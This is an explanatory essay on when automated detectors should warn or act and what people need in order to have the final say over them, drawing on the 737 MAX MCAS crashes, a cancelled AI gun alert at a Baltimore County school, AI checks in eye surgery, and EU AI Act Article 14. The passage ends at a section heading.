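The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) shows what can happen when a machine acts on poor evidence. Boeing added it to the 737 MAX to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the wing met the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

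On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, that sensor gave a false high reading. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used switches on their controls to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

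#### Why the model would have missed the danger

Inagaki and Sheridan's formulas give the probability of a single wrong intervention. A broken sensor tends to stay broken, so after MCAS's first wrong intervention, the next was almost certain to be wrong too. If false readings had been independent and occurred once in 1,000 checks, the chance of two wrong interventions in a row would have been one in a million. A system can therefore have a low average rate of false interventions and still make dozens on one flight because of a single fault.

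Repetition also made the interventions more harmful. Pilots could reverse any single movement of the tail by pressing a switch, but they couldn't safely keep doing so while they dealt with other alarms and tried to work out what was wrong. Any part of a movement they didn't reverse added to the next one.

MCAS also kept operating despite good evidence that it was wrong. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stopped the electric motor from moving the tail in the opposite direction. Boeing disabled this cut-off for MCAS because a pilot might well be pulling back in the situation MCAS was meant to correct. The change made sense if the sensor was right, but it removed the pilots' most natural way to overrule the system if the sensor was wrong.

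Formally, MCAS was soft protection, because pilots could stop it by turning off power to the motor with two switches. A crew had done so on the same Lion Air aircraft the evening before the crash. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual, so the crew of Flight 610 had to diagnose a system they did not know about. The Ethiopian crew, who flew after Boeing had issued instructions, turned off the power. By then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail's hand wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS acted again.

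Billings warned in 1991 against what he called insubordinate automation. One example was an engine controller that cut an engine's power to idle if it detected excessive speed, whether or not the other engines were working. Another was an early device that turned a failed engine's propeller edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It helped pilots when it worked, but several accidents occurred after it shut down healthy engines without first alerting the crew.

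Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and stay inactive if they disagreed. The new version acts only once each time the sensors indicate a steep angle, and never more strongly than pilots can counter with the control column. US regulators allowed the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. The changes reduce the chance of a false intervention, limit its harm and make it easier to override, but MCAS still acts automatically.

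### What decides between warning and acting

The break-even formula for automatic braking shows why such different designs can each be right. In the example, with 70% of drivers heeding the warning and a loss of 50 units for each false braking event, the car should brake if its interventions are right at least 14% of the time. That figure changes with the circumstances:

| Change to the example | Interventions that must be right before acting beats warning |
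|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Nobody can respond to a warning | 5% |
| 95% of people respond to a warning | 49% |
| A false action is easy to undo and loses only 5 units | 1.3% |
| A false action loses 500 units | 62% |

*Time* matters because the less there is, the fewer people can respond to a warning. Auto GCAS acts when the pilot has practically no time left, so a warning would achieve almost nothing. An airline crew that gets a ground warning early enough can usually avoid the crash, so an automatic pull-up would add less.

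The harm a false action does depends on how easily it can be undone. A brief pull-up by a fighter at low altitude is easy to undo. Hard braking in front of a lorry may not be, and shutting down the only healthy engine is not. The MCAS crashes showed that designers have to consider the whole sequence of actions a faulty detector could set off.

Detector quality determines whether the interventions reach the required figure. The measurement of that quality has to include persistent faults and come from the conditions in which the machine will act. A braking system that is reliable at 30 miles per hour in daylight may not be reliable at 80 miles per hour in the dark.

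*Ease of override* can reduce both the harm of a false action and the benefit of a justified one. Suppose drivers cancelled four in five false braking events before any harm occurred, reducing the average loss from 50 units to 10. If they never cancelled justified braking, acting would be better than warning once the probability that braking was justified exceeded about 3%. If they also cancelled one in five justified events, that threshold would rise to about 8%. If they cancelled three in ten justified events, automatic braking would prevent no more accidents than a warning, and warning would be the better choice at any probability.

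If an emergency is too short for a person to respond to a warning, it is usually also too short for them to override the machine. A designer who chooses automatic action for that reason can't rely on the person to stop the machine when the detector is wrong, and has to make false actions rare or harmless in advance.

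## What a person needs to have the final say

A job description or a law can give a person the power to decide whether an intervention happens, but they have the final say only if they can use that power in practice. They need enough time, competence, information that doesn't all come from the detector, and the standing to contradict a machine or a superior. Their decision must also reach everyone who acts. If any of these conditions is missing, their authority is nominal.

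### Why authority fails without each condition

Suppose a reviewer must approve or reject each alarm but sees only the alarm itself. The reviewer can't tell right alarms from false ones, so the share they approve, *a*, will be about the same for both. The detection rate falls from *d* to *d* × *a* and the false-alarm rate from *f* to *f* × *a*. The ratio between them doesn't change, and neither does the predictive value. A reviewer who rejects half the alarms prevents half the needless interventions and half the useful ones, as rejecting alarms at random would. To do better, the reviewer needs other information, such as the camera picture, a second instrument or a look at the patient.

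The reviewer also needs *time* to notice the alarm, understand it, decide and act before the intervention takes effect. A driver whose car brakes by mistake has only a few seconds to do all of this. Having too many decisions to make can also leave too little time for each. An official who receives 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds per alert, including the time to find the records that would show whether the alert is right.

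*Competence* means knowing the work well enough to recognise a wrong alarm and the machine well enough to stop it. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment didn't notice the AI had failed, and the crew of Lion Air Flight 610 didn't know MCAS existed, so their power to overrule the machine was of little use.

A decision also has to reach the machine or people carrying out the intervention. A machine needs a switch that works. If people are intervening, each of them has to learn that someone has cancelled the alarm. This makes cancelling an alarm harder than raising one, because a cancellation can fail if even one recipient misses it, while an alarm needs only one to respond.

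Finally, people may know that an alarm is wrong and still not dare to dismiss it. Suppose an employee would lose *K* for dismissing a real alarm and *L* for acting on a false one. As in the break-even formula, the employee's safest course is to act whenever the probability that the alarm is right exceeds *L* / (*K* + *L*). If an employer fires people for ignoring a real alarm but never complains when they act on a false one, *L* is close to zero, and employees will act on almost any alarm. They lack the *standing* to use their right to say no safely. Someone who has to interrupt a superior may face the opposite incentives, since a needless interruption can bring a rebuke, while silence often goes unnoticed.

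### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, a 16-year-old student was eating crisps with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told Griffin (2025) that police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him; they found an empty Doritos bag.

Formally, the school district's safety department had the final say on alerts from the school's gun detection system. The system, made by the Virginia company Omnilert, searches camera images for objects that look like firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's monitoring staff review any detection above a set threshold before they pass it to the school. Staff in the safety department then validate or cancel the alert, and they notify the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive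 alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

The district's statement, issued with the county police, gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it. |
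| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated and reported its findings that November. According to the Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that someone zooming in on a phone this way could overlook the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. The principal noticed that message only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

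#### Which condition failed

The three reviewers had most of what they needed. The image gave them evidence of their own, they recognised the mistake within two minutes, and nobody disputed their right to cancel the alert. But although they cancelled it 11 minutes before the principal made the report, their decision didn't reach the principal or the officers who drove to the school.

The inspector general found that 15 people had received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department. If each of the 15 independently noticed 95% of messages, at least one would almost certainly see any alert, but all 15 would see a cancellation only 46% of the time. The district had planned for the police to come only if its reviewers agreed with the detector, but any recipient who missed a cancellation could still set off an armed response.

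Information was also lost as people passed the alert on. The first officer was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which left out that a detector had raised the alert and that reviewers had already dismissed it. In WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, several officers study the picture at the scene and conclude that it looks more like a bag than a weapon. They were competent to judge the picture, but did so only after handcuffing a teenager.

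The principal mistakenly believed that the gun alert was still active, which makes the decision easier to understand. Ignoring an active alert could lead to deaths, so even a small probability that it is real justifies a call. More training could help principals recognize when an alert has been cancelled. The district said it had given training, but the inspector general could not verify this because there were no attendance logs. A phone display that keeps the word "cancelled" on top of the picture would help even a principal who had forgotten the training.

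#### How often the detector was right

According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required police notification, so fewer than one in 2,500 initial detections did.

Some of the forwarded alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so the figures don't prove the allegation in the students' lawsuit that more than 99% were false. Nobody can calculate the detector's predictive value without a count of those cases, but the figures show that the district relied heavily on people to dismiss the detector's alerts.

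The investigators concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, not simply to a crisp packet. They found no bias, noting that the software doesn't use race or gender. The student's grandfather still believes that racial bias played a part. Leaving race out of the software's inputs doesn't settle this, because a detector can still make more mistakes with one group than another. Someone would have to compare both the false-alarm rates for different groups and how often staff call the police on each group after similar alerts.

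#### What comes only from the lawsuit

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual school and police officials on November 17, 2026. Their complaint, which their lawyers summarise in *Omnilert* (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law), alleges that the company's reviewers missed the error, that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot of the original alert without checking whether it was still active, and that police handcuffed and searched all four students. No court has ruled on these claims.

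If the claim about the screenshot is true, it helps explain why the cancellation had no effect. A screenshot doesn't update, so everyone who received it would have seen an active alert.

Matthews also reports that, according to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that a gun was present. A score of 90% is a probability in the ordinary sense only if about nine in ten alerts with that score show a gun. Few forwarded alerts needed the police, so a recipient who took the number literally would probably have been badly misled.

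The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. The students' lawyers want cancellations logged automatically in the police dispatch system, and they want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. These steps address the failure more directly than the inspector general's because they don't depend on every recipient reading every message. The lawyers also want the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That rule would need an exception for a principal who sees a gun in person, since the reviewers can be wrong too.

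### A correct alarm in the operating theatre

The people who corrected the detector's error in Baltimore County couldn't make their correction take effect. At a Japanese eye hospital, the person who received a detector's warning couldn't get the surgeon to act on it, even though the warning was correct.

Eye surgeons occasionally treat the wrong eye or implant the wrong lens. Tabuchi, Ishitobi and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale observational study of AI-based patient and surgical material verification system*, describe software at Tsukazaki Hospital that looks for such mistakes. A nurse carries a tablet that checks the patient's face at the entrance to the operating theatre. Inside the theatre, it checks the side of the operation and the lens. Checking the side takes about three seconds on average, and checking the lens takes about nine.

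The researchers compared two periods of about two years each, covering 37,529 operations:

| | Before the system (March 2019 to March 2021) | With the system (March 2022 to March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 18,767 | 18,762 |
| Errors | 1 | 5 |
| Near misses | 9 | 30 |

The difference in errors is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.125). The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.58 to 42.8, so the data fit anything from a moderate fall in errors to a very large rise. This was also a before-and-after study at a single hospital, and other things may have changed between the two periods.

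Tabuchi and colleagues think the apparent rise reflects better detection of errors. This is plausible, because the system records pictures, and in one case these revealed an error that the doctor had not recognised at the time. But better detection could also explain the statistically significant increase in near misses, which weakens that finding. The nine earlier near misses came from staff reports and the 30 later ones from the software. The increase suggests that the software detects mistakes that people don't notice or report, but it can't show that fewer patients suffered errors.

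Staff had not used the AI check in four of the five errors. In two of these, they implanted lenses prepared for other patients, and the software could not yet recognise the lens models. In another, a nurse urged a doctor to do the standard check before the procedure, but the doctor refused and then injected Botox into the wrong eye.

#### The error that the software flagged

The remaining error happened in September 2023. Someone had placed the surgical drape incorrectly, and four staff members missed this during the standard check. The software flagged it repeatedly. Tabuchi and colleagues write in one passage that a nurse hesitated to alert the surgeon, and in their list of errors that the nurse could not relay the warning even after eight attempts. The patient received a local anaesthetic injection in the wrong eye but suffered no lasting harm.

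On either account, the nurse had a correct warning and apparently had time to pass it on, but didn't have the authority to stop a surgeon. The surgeon could have stopped but didn't have the nurse's information, so the surgeon's authority over this decision was also in name only.

Staff usually acted on the software's warnings. It flagged 31 mistakes, and staff corrected 30 of them, the near misses, before they reached the patient. A more accurate detector could not have prevented the remaining error, because the software had already flagged it.

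Tabuchi and colleagues call for clear communication protocols and for operating theatres where staff feel safe to speak up. A hospital could also make the warning depend less on the nurse's courage, for example by having staff hold back the syringe until the check has passed or the surgeon has given a reason for going ahead without it. The surgeon would still have the final say, but would know about the warning before deciding.

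Such a rule would cause some needless delays. In 0.24% of operations, or about 45 over the two years, the check of the side failed because the photographs were poor. Rechecking the patient's records in those cases seems worth the small delay to prevent an injection in the wrong eye.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, makes some of these conditions legal duties. Article 14 requires providers of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the organisation that uses it to implement.

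As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
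- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

These duties cover competence well and information fairly well. They only imply a need for time, since a person who can't react before the harm occurs can hardly oversee a system effectively. The Act is less clear about whether the person's decision must reach everyone who acts on the system's output. The reviewers in Baltimore County could disregard and reverse the detector's output, and they did. A similar product might satisfy much of Article 14 even if police still respond to a cancelled alert.

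The Act also warns against relying too much on a machine, but not against ignoring one that is right. It requires that overseers have authority, but the authority to reject the software's output would not have helped the nurse, who needed the authority to make a surgeon listen to it.

#### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a person in a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although a mistaken identification in these areas can do great harm.

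Reviewing separately is important because a second confirmation may add very little if the second reviewer can see that the first has already confirmed a match. In the Japanese operating theatre, four people took part in the same check and all overlooked the same misplaced drape.

Neither case would fall under this rule, even in the EU. Omnilert's software detects objects and doesn't identify people. The hospital's software only confirms that patients are who they are supposed to be, and the Act treats that kind of verification separately.

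#### When the duties begin

Article 14 does not yet apply. The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which the law firm Cooley says took effect on July 27. The leasing trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into products.

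The stand-alone systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes. The list covers certain uses in areas such as education and law enforcement. It does not obviously include a camera system for detecting guns in schools, because its education entries concern matters such as admissions, grading and cheating in tests.

### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

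An inspector can easily confirm that a system has a stop button and a manual, but will find it harder to tell whether people can oversee it "effectively". PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that the EU postponed the duties so that the standards needed to clarify them would be ready in time.

Counting how often people override the system is not enough. An overseer who rejects 1% of its outputs may be inattentive, or the system may be wrong only 1% of the time. A better test would examine each condition directly:

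| Condition | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Information | List what the overseer can see besides the detector's output, and check whether it differs between right and false alarms. |
| Time | Measure how long it takes from the alarm to a completed stop, and compare this with the time until harm occurs. |
| Competence | Plant known detector mistakes in normal work and count how many the overseer catches. |
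| Reach | Cancel practice alarms and see whether anyone still acts on them. |
| Standing | Stage a drill in which a senior colleague ignores a correct warning. |

Some of these tests are feasible. If overseers catch all of 29 planted mistakes, the tester can be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of similar ones. Showing with the same confidence that they catch at least 99% would require them to catch all of 299 planted mistakes.

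Rare failures of communication are much harder to rule out. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one cancelled alert in 1,000 leads to a call to the police, a school district would need about 3,000 practice cancellations with no calls. But a district that has already received thousands of real alerts could compare its log of cancellations with police call records, which might reveal cancelled alerts that still led to a call but ended harmlessly.

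Standing is the most difficult condition to test, because people are braver in a drill than with a real, impatient surgeon. Awareness of automation bias is also hard to test. An employee can define the term in a training quiz and still accept a system's wrong answer the next morning, so a certificate is poor evidence that the employee remains "aware" of the bias while working.

Testing is therefore possible, but much of it has to happen where people use the system. A manufacturer can test the stop button before selling the product, but not whether a particular hospital's nurses will contradict its surgeons.

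### The moral crumple zone

A person who has authority only on paper may still get the blame when something goes wrong. In her 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it, even though the operator had little control over what happened.

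One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe the valve was closed, because it showed only whether the control system had signalled the valve to close. Much of the blame fell on the operators, although they were relying on a misleading display that others had designed.

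The nurse in the Japanese hospital could easily have ended up in the same position. If the patient had lost their sight, investigators would have found a record of repeated warnings on a tablet the nurse was holding. They might have concluded that the nurse failed to pass the warnings on, even though the surgeon controlled the injection and the hospital had given the nurse no way to stop it.

The idea fits the Kenwood principal less well. The principal decided to report the alert, and a call to the safety department might have prevented the armed response. But the principal didn't choose to send alerts and cancellations as separate text messages, or to send them to people who had no role in reviewing them. Those decisions made the mistake likely, and an account that mentions only the principal would leave them out.

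#### Why someone still has to answer

The usual reply to Elish is that someone must remain answerable, because otherwise everyone can blame someone else. The aftermath of the Kenwood alert shows that this danger is real. Police had handcuffed a teenager for holding a snack, yet each organisation defended its own part. The district's superintendent said the program "did what it was supposed to do", and Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had responded as designed, according to Government Technology's *AI Monitoring Mistake at Baltimore Schools Sparks Controversy*. The county police told WMAR-2 News that their officers had responded appropriately to the information they had.

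Naming the person responsible can prevent this, because people who have been harmed then know whom to ask for an explanation, and someone who expects to give one has a reason to look carefully beforehand. The students' lawyers similarly argue that an AI system doesn't relieve officials of the duty to use their own judgement.

The reply is right that someone has to be answerable, but that person need not be whoever was closest to the accident. Elish objects to blaming people for what they don't control, and an organisation can avoid this by making people answerable for what they do control. At Kenwood, the principal could answer for not checking the alert's status, the district for its procedures and training, the police for what their dispatchers verify, and Omnilert for how a cancelled alert looks on a phone. The district could still name one person to ensure that cancellations work, provided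 they had the power to change the procedures.

The lawsuit may help decide how much of this responsibility falls on the manufacturer (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held*). Omnilert also faces a suit over an alleged miss. Matthews reports that a student injured in a January 2025 school shooting in Nashville sued the company in May 2026, claiming its software had failed to detect the gunman's weapon.

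The two cases could influence how manufacturers set their alarm thresholds. If courts held manufacturers liable only for misses, manufacturers would have a reason to lower the threshold and leave schools to deal with the extra false alarms. If manufacturers were liable for both misses and false alarms, they would have a reason to weigh one against the other. But if courts always blamed the person who handled the alert, manufacturers would have less reason to improve the detector or the way it announces a cancellation.

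## Matching the intervention to the detector's reliability

A workplace that can't make its detector more accurate can still choose what happens when an alarm sounds, who sees it first, and how soon someone finds out that the detector has stopped helping. Designers have several rules for making these choices, but none works everywhere, and some have much better evidence than others.

### Stronger evidence, stronger response

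A simple alarm is either on or off, although the evidence behind it varies in strength. In a graded design, weak evidence produces a quiet cue, such as a mark on a screen. Strong evidence produces an interruption, such as a sound, and only very strong evidence makes the machine act. This follows from the break-even formula, because a needless mark does far less harm than a needless emergency stop.

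A *likelihood alarm* applies the idea to warnings by indicating roughly how likely an error is. In 1988, Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested one on people who were doing a tracking task while watching a display of four numbers for a signal. They found that likelihood alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, tested whether more alarm levels help. Their 44 students used mental arithmetic to order chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system judged containers of the finished product. About 30 of every 100 containers were faulty. Every version of the alarm flagged 68, and the students could not check whether an alert was right.

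| | One alert level | Two levels | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red alerts acted on | 38 of 68 (43% right) | 16 of 16 (88% right) | 16 of 16 (88% right) |
| Amber alerts acted on | | | 12 of 18 (50% right) |
| Yellow alerts acted on | | 12 of 52 (29% right) | 1 of 34 (18% right) |
| Faulty containers repaired (estimate) | 16 | 17 | 20 |
| Needless repairs (estimate) | 22 | 11 | 9 |

Both estimates assume that students couldn't tell right alerts from wrong ones of the same colour. The graded alarms significantly reduced needless repairs, but the difference in missed faults could be due to chance.

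With three levels, students responded to a yellow alert almost as if there were no alert. A simpler alarm that sounded only for the red and amber cases might therefore work just as well. It would flag 34 containers, about 23 of them faulty, and miss seven faults. If students acted on every alert, only those seven faults would get through, compared with about 14 under the sensitive one-level alarm. *Do we really need more stages?*, a later experiment, tested such an alarm and found that participants missed fewer faults with it than with any of the other designs, although the alarm itself missed more.

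These students had no raw data, and faults were common. Wickens and Colcombe found no advantage for three alert levels over two on a cockpit traffic display. A quiet alert level can also be unfair to the operator. Ignoring yellow alerts was sensible in the experiment, because only about six of the 34 concerned a real fault and a needless repair was penalised as heavily as a missed fault. But an investigator who looked only at those six would see someone ignoring warnings.

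### Asking before acting

When a machine detects a possible error, it can pause and prompt a person nearby to check. This is useful when that person can easily see whether something is wrong and a short pause does no harm.

In *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025) built a robot arm that looks for its own mistakes in the reactions of the person working with it. Software tracks the person's facial movements and speech. The robot stops if more than half of a four-second window looks like a reaction to an error and the robot has moved within the past three seconds. It then asks a question such as "Is everything going according to plan?" If the person reports no problem, the software raises its threshold for facial reactions, then gradually lowers it to its previous level.

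In a test with 28 people on bench assembly and box packing, half worked with this robot and half with one that waited for them to report its mistakes. The questioning robot detected errors about two seconds sooner in both tasks (9.0 versus 11.2 seconds in assembly, 4.8 versus 6.7 in packing), partly because people reported errors faster when the robot sometimes asked. They also rated it a better teammate.

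The practical gain is less than two seconds, because the time for facial reactions was measured only until the software first suspected an error, before anyone had answered the question. The paper doesn't report how many questions were needless. People apparently didn't mind them, but each person had only one session with the robot, and questions that seem attentive at first may become irritating after a few weeks.

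A more basic limit is that the robot can't catch a mistake the person overlooks, and the researchers counted only errors that people reported seeing. The adjustable threshold also depends on the person, because wrongly answering that all is well makes the robot less likely to ask again soon. In an emergency, there would be no time to ask.

### Nurses who read the alerts first

Another way to protect busy staff from false alarms is to have someone else read the alarms first. Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, does this for patients on ordinary wards who may be about to deteriorate.

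Every hour, the software uses laboratory results, vital signs and other records to estimate each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It issues an alert when the risk reaches 8%. Responding at that level of risk would break even if responding to a patient who was about to deteriorate did about 11.5 times as much good as a needless response did harm.

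During a pilot at two hospitals, ward staff could see the scores on their screens. *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?* (Paulson, Dummett and colleagues, 2020) describes how Kaiser removed them for the wider programme and had specially trained nurses monitor the scores remotely instead. These nurses read the patient's record and contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and consults a doctor. According to *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, the rapid-response nurse has three hours to act, and compliance has stayed above 90%.

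The programme handles about 16,000 alerts a year, which is one every 33 minutes for the remote team but only about two a day for each hospital. A single hospital could hardly justify employing someone around the clock to read so few. Kaiser also allotted each hospital 4.2 full-time rapid-response nurses, just enough to keep one on duty at all times if each works 40 hours a week.

#### What happened to the patients

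Kaiser introduced the programme at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared patients who reached the threshold at hospitals with the programme with patients who reached it at hospitals that did not have the programme yet. For patients at hospitals without the programme, the researchers calculated afterwards when an alert would have occurred.

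| | With the programme | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Deaths within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |
| Patients admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |

Escobar and colleagues found that the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%), after adjusting for illness, age, time trends and other differences. They also checked whether the alerts drew attention away from other patients. Among ward patients who never reached the threshold, deaths were no more common with the programme.

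The study was not a randomised trial. The order of the hospitals was random for only the first three and depended on practical considerations for the rest. The researchers found no clear change in treatment that would explain the lower mortality, and they can't rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

The study also does not show that the remote nurses were responsible for the improvement, since no hospital used the same software without them. Escobar and colleagues cite a study of another automated score, shown directly to ward staff, in which nurses largely ignored the alerts and outcomes did not improve. But RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey sends its alerts straight to rapid-response teams, and Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, reports that mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6% in a study of 23,132 high-risk patients there. Rutgers Health's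 *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the researchers credited a combination of staff education, greater awareness and alerts, rather than the algorithm alone. A screening tier may therefore be only one of several ways to get the right person to respond.

Like any series check, the tier can't help patients who trigger no alert. At Kaiser's threshold, the software detects 49% of deteriorations, so ward staff still have to find the rest through their usual checks.

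### Setting an alarm budget

Kaiser's threshold produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Many hospital devices sound alarms far more often. *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events* (McFarlane, Doig and colleagues, 2018) cites studies that found 96 to 350 alarms per bed per day, of which 80% to more than 99% were false or needed no action. At those rates, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm every two to eight minutes.

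With an alarm budget, managers first work out how many alarms staff can investigate properly, and engineers then set the threshold to produce about that many.

When staff can't respond to every alarm, a stricter threshold can help them catch more errors. Suppose the invented detector with a light on a screen checks 1,000 cases, 40 of them with errors. Its best threshold on paper produces about 410 alarms and catches 38 errors if staff respond to every alarm. If they had time for only 60 and chose them at random, they would find fewer than six errors on average. A stricter threshold that produced only 60 alarms would catch about 24 errors, because staff could respond to all of them.

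With enough extra staff to check 120 alarms instead of 60, the team would find six or seven more errors. If each error could kill someone, managers should probably hire another person rather than accept the stricter threshold.

Alarms don't arrive evenly, however. A storm or a failing sensor can use up a day's alarm budget in an hour. Designers should therefore treat the budget as an average to aim for, because a hard cap would silence the detector for the rest of the day, even though a storm may also cause real errors.

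McFarlane and colleagues doubt the value of focusing on the number of alarms, because three decades of research on reducing it have produced few results that hospitals use. They instead gave nurses a wearable display that helps them see what each alarm is about. In a simulated ward with 16 nurses, the median response time to important alarms fell from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes. The lead author worked for Philips, which makes patient monitors, and a simulation can't show whether nurses would still respond as quickly after months of use. But making alarms easier to understand is compatible with reducing their number, since an alarm that takes less time to check leaves nurses more time for the others.

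### Suppressing alarms that people don't need

A detector can also stay within its limit on alerts by taking account of the situation. At the children's intensive care unit described in *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, sounded more than twice as often as staff wanted. Routine respiratory treatments set off about 15% of the alerts. Suppressing the alert during those treatments would still leave at least 1.7 times as many alerts as staff wanted. Staff would also need another way to notice a child who developed sepsis during a treatment.

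Some alarms are unnecessary because the person already knows what is happening. Kass explains in *Unnecessary alarms* that collision warnings rely on physical measurements, while drivers also consider what they and other road users intend to do, and so may expect the conflict to resolve itself.

Herdt, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2025), in *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms*, tried to detect such knowledge from where people look. Twenty-four engineering students watched gauges from a simulated plant while controlling the water level in a tank. The software muted a gauge's alarm and replaced its yellow highlight with a yellow outline if the student had looked at the gauge at least twice between four seconds and one second before the alarm, and the gauge met a further condition, such as being close to its limit.

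Students preferred the muted alarms but controlled the tank no better. The researchers had asked them to click on any gauge they expected to set off an alarm. Students were more likely to have predicted the muted alarms than the unmuted ones, but they had still failed to predict many of the muted ones. The software muted alarms most often for gauges that fluctuated, possibly because the movement caught the students' eyes. Looking at a gauge repeatedly can also mean that someone is puzzled by it.

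A suppression rule is a second detector, for unnecessary alarms, and it needs its own test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 alarms are right, and that a rule suppresses 400 alarms, four of them right. Then 1% of the suppressed alarms were right, and the share of right alarms among the rest rises from 10% to 16%. The rule is worth using if the break-even probability is 5%, but not if it is 0.5%. This calculation is possible only if the system records the alarms it suppresses.

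Suppression should also end automatically. A system at Duke University's hospitals recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, and after sending a page it holds back further notifications about that patient for six hours, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. The pause prevents repeated pages as new data come in, but a patient can deteriorate a great deal in six hours. A safer version would page again during the pause if the risk rose well above the level that triggered the first page.

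### Starting with a step that can be undone

If a machine has to act before anyone can check, its first action should be easy for people to reverse. The robot that paused to ask a question lost a few seconds when it was wrong. A bank can hold a payment for an hour before rejecting it, and a car can stiffen its steering (soft protection) instead of taking control from the driver. A pause gives people time to find better evidence before the machine does anything permanent.

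Pausing can be dangerous. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a car that stops in a tunnel may cause an accident. Designers have to identify a safe temporary state for each situation, though some situations have none.

An intervention should also expire unless new evidence supports it. For a machine, that evidence should come from a different source where possible, because a broken sensor can repeat the same false reading every few seconds. MCAS kept renewing its action on readings from the same faulty sensor. For an alert sent to people, expiry makes cancellation less dependent on a second message. If the gun alert at Kenwood High School had been set to expire after five minutes unless the reviewers confirmed it, the principal would have had no active alert to report at 7:17. An expiry time printed on the picture would also have stayed visible in a screenshot.

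If unanswered alerts expire, a real alert would also lapse if the reviewers were away from their desks. The system could pass an unanswered alert to a second reviewer before it expired. For a threat as serious as a gun, a school might send unanswered alerts to the police and accept the additional false alarms. Whichever rule the school chose, staff would need to practise cancelling alerts with everyone who receives them.

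### Testing without anyone watching, then with people

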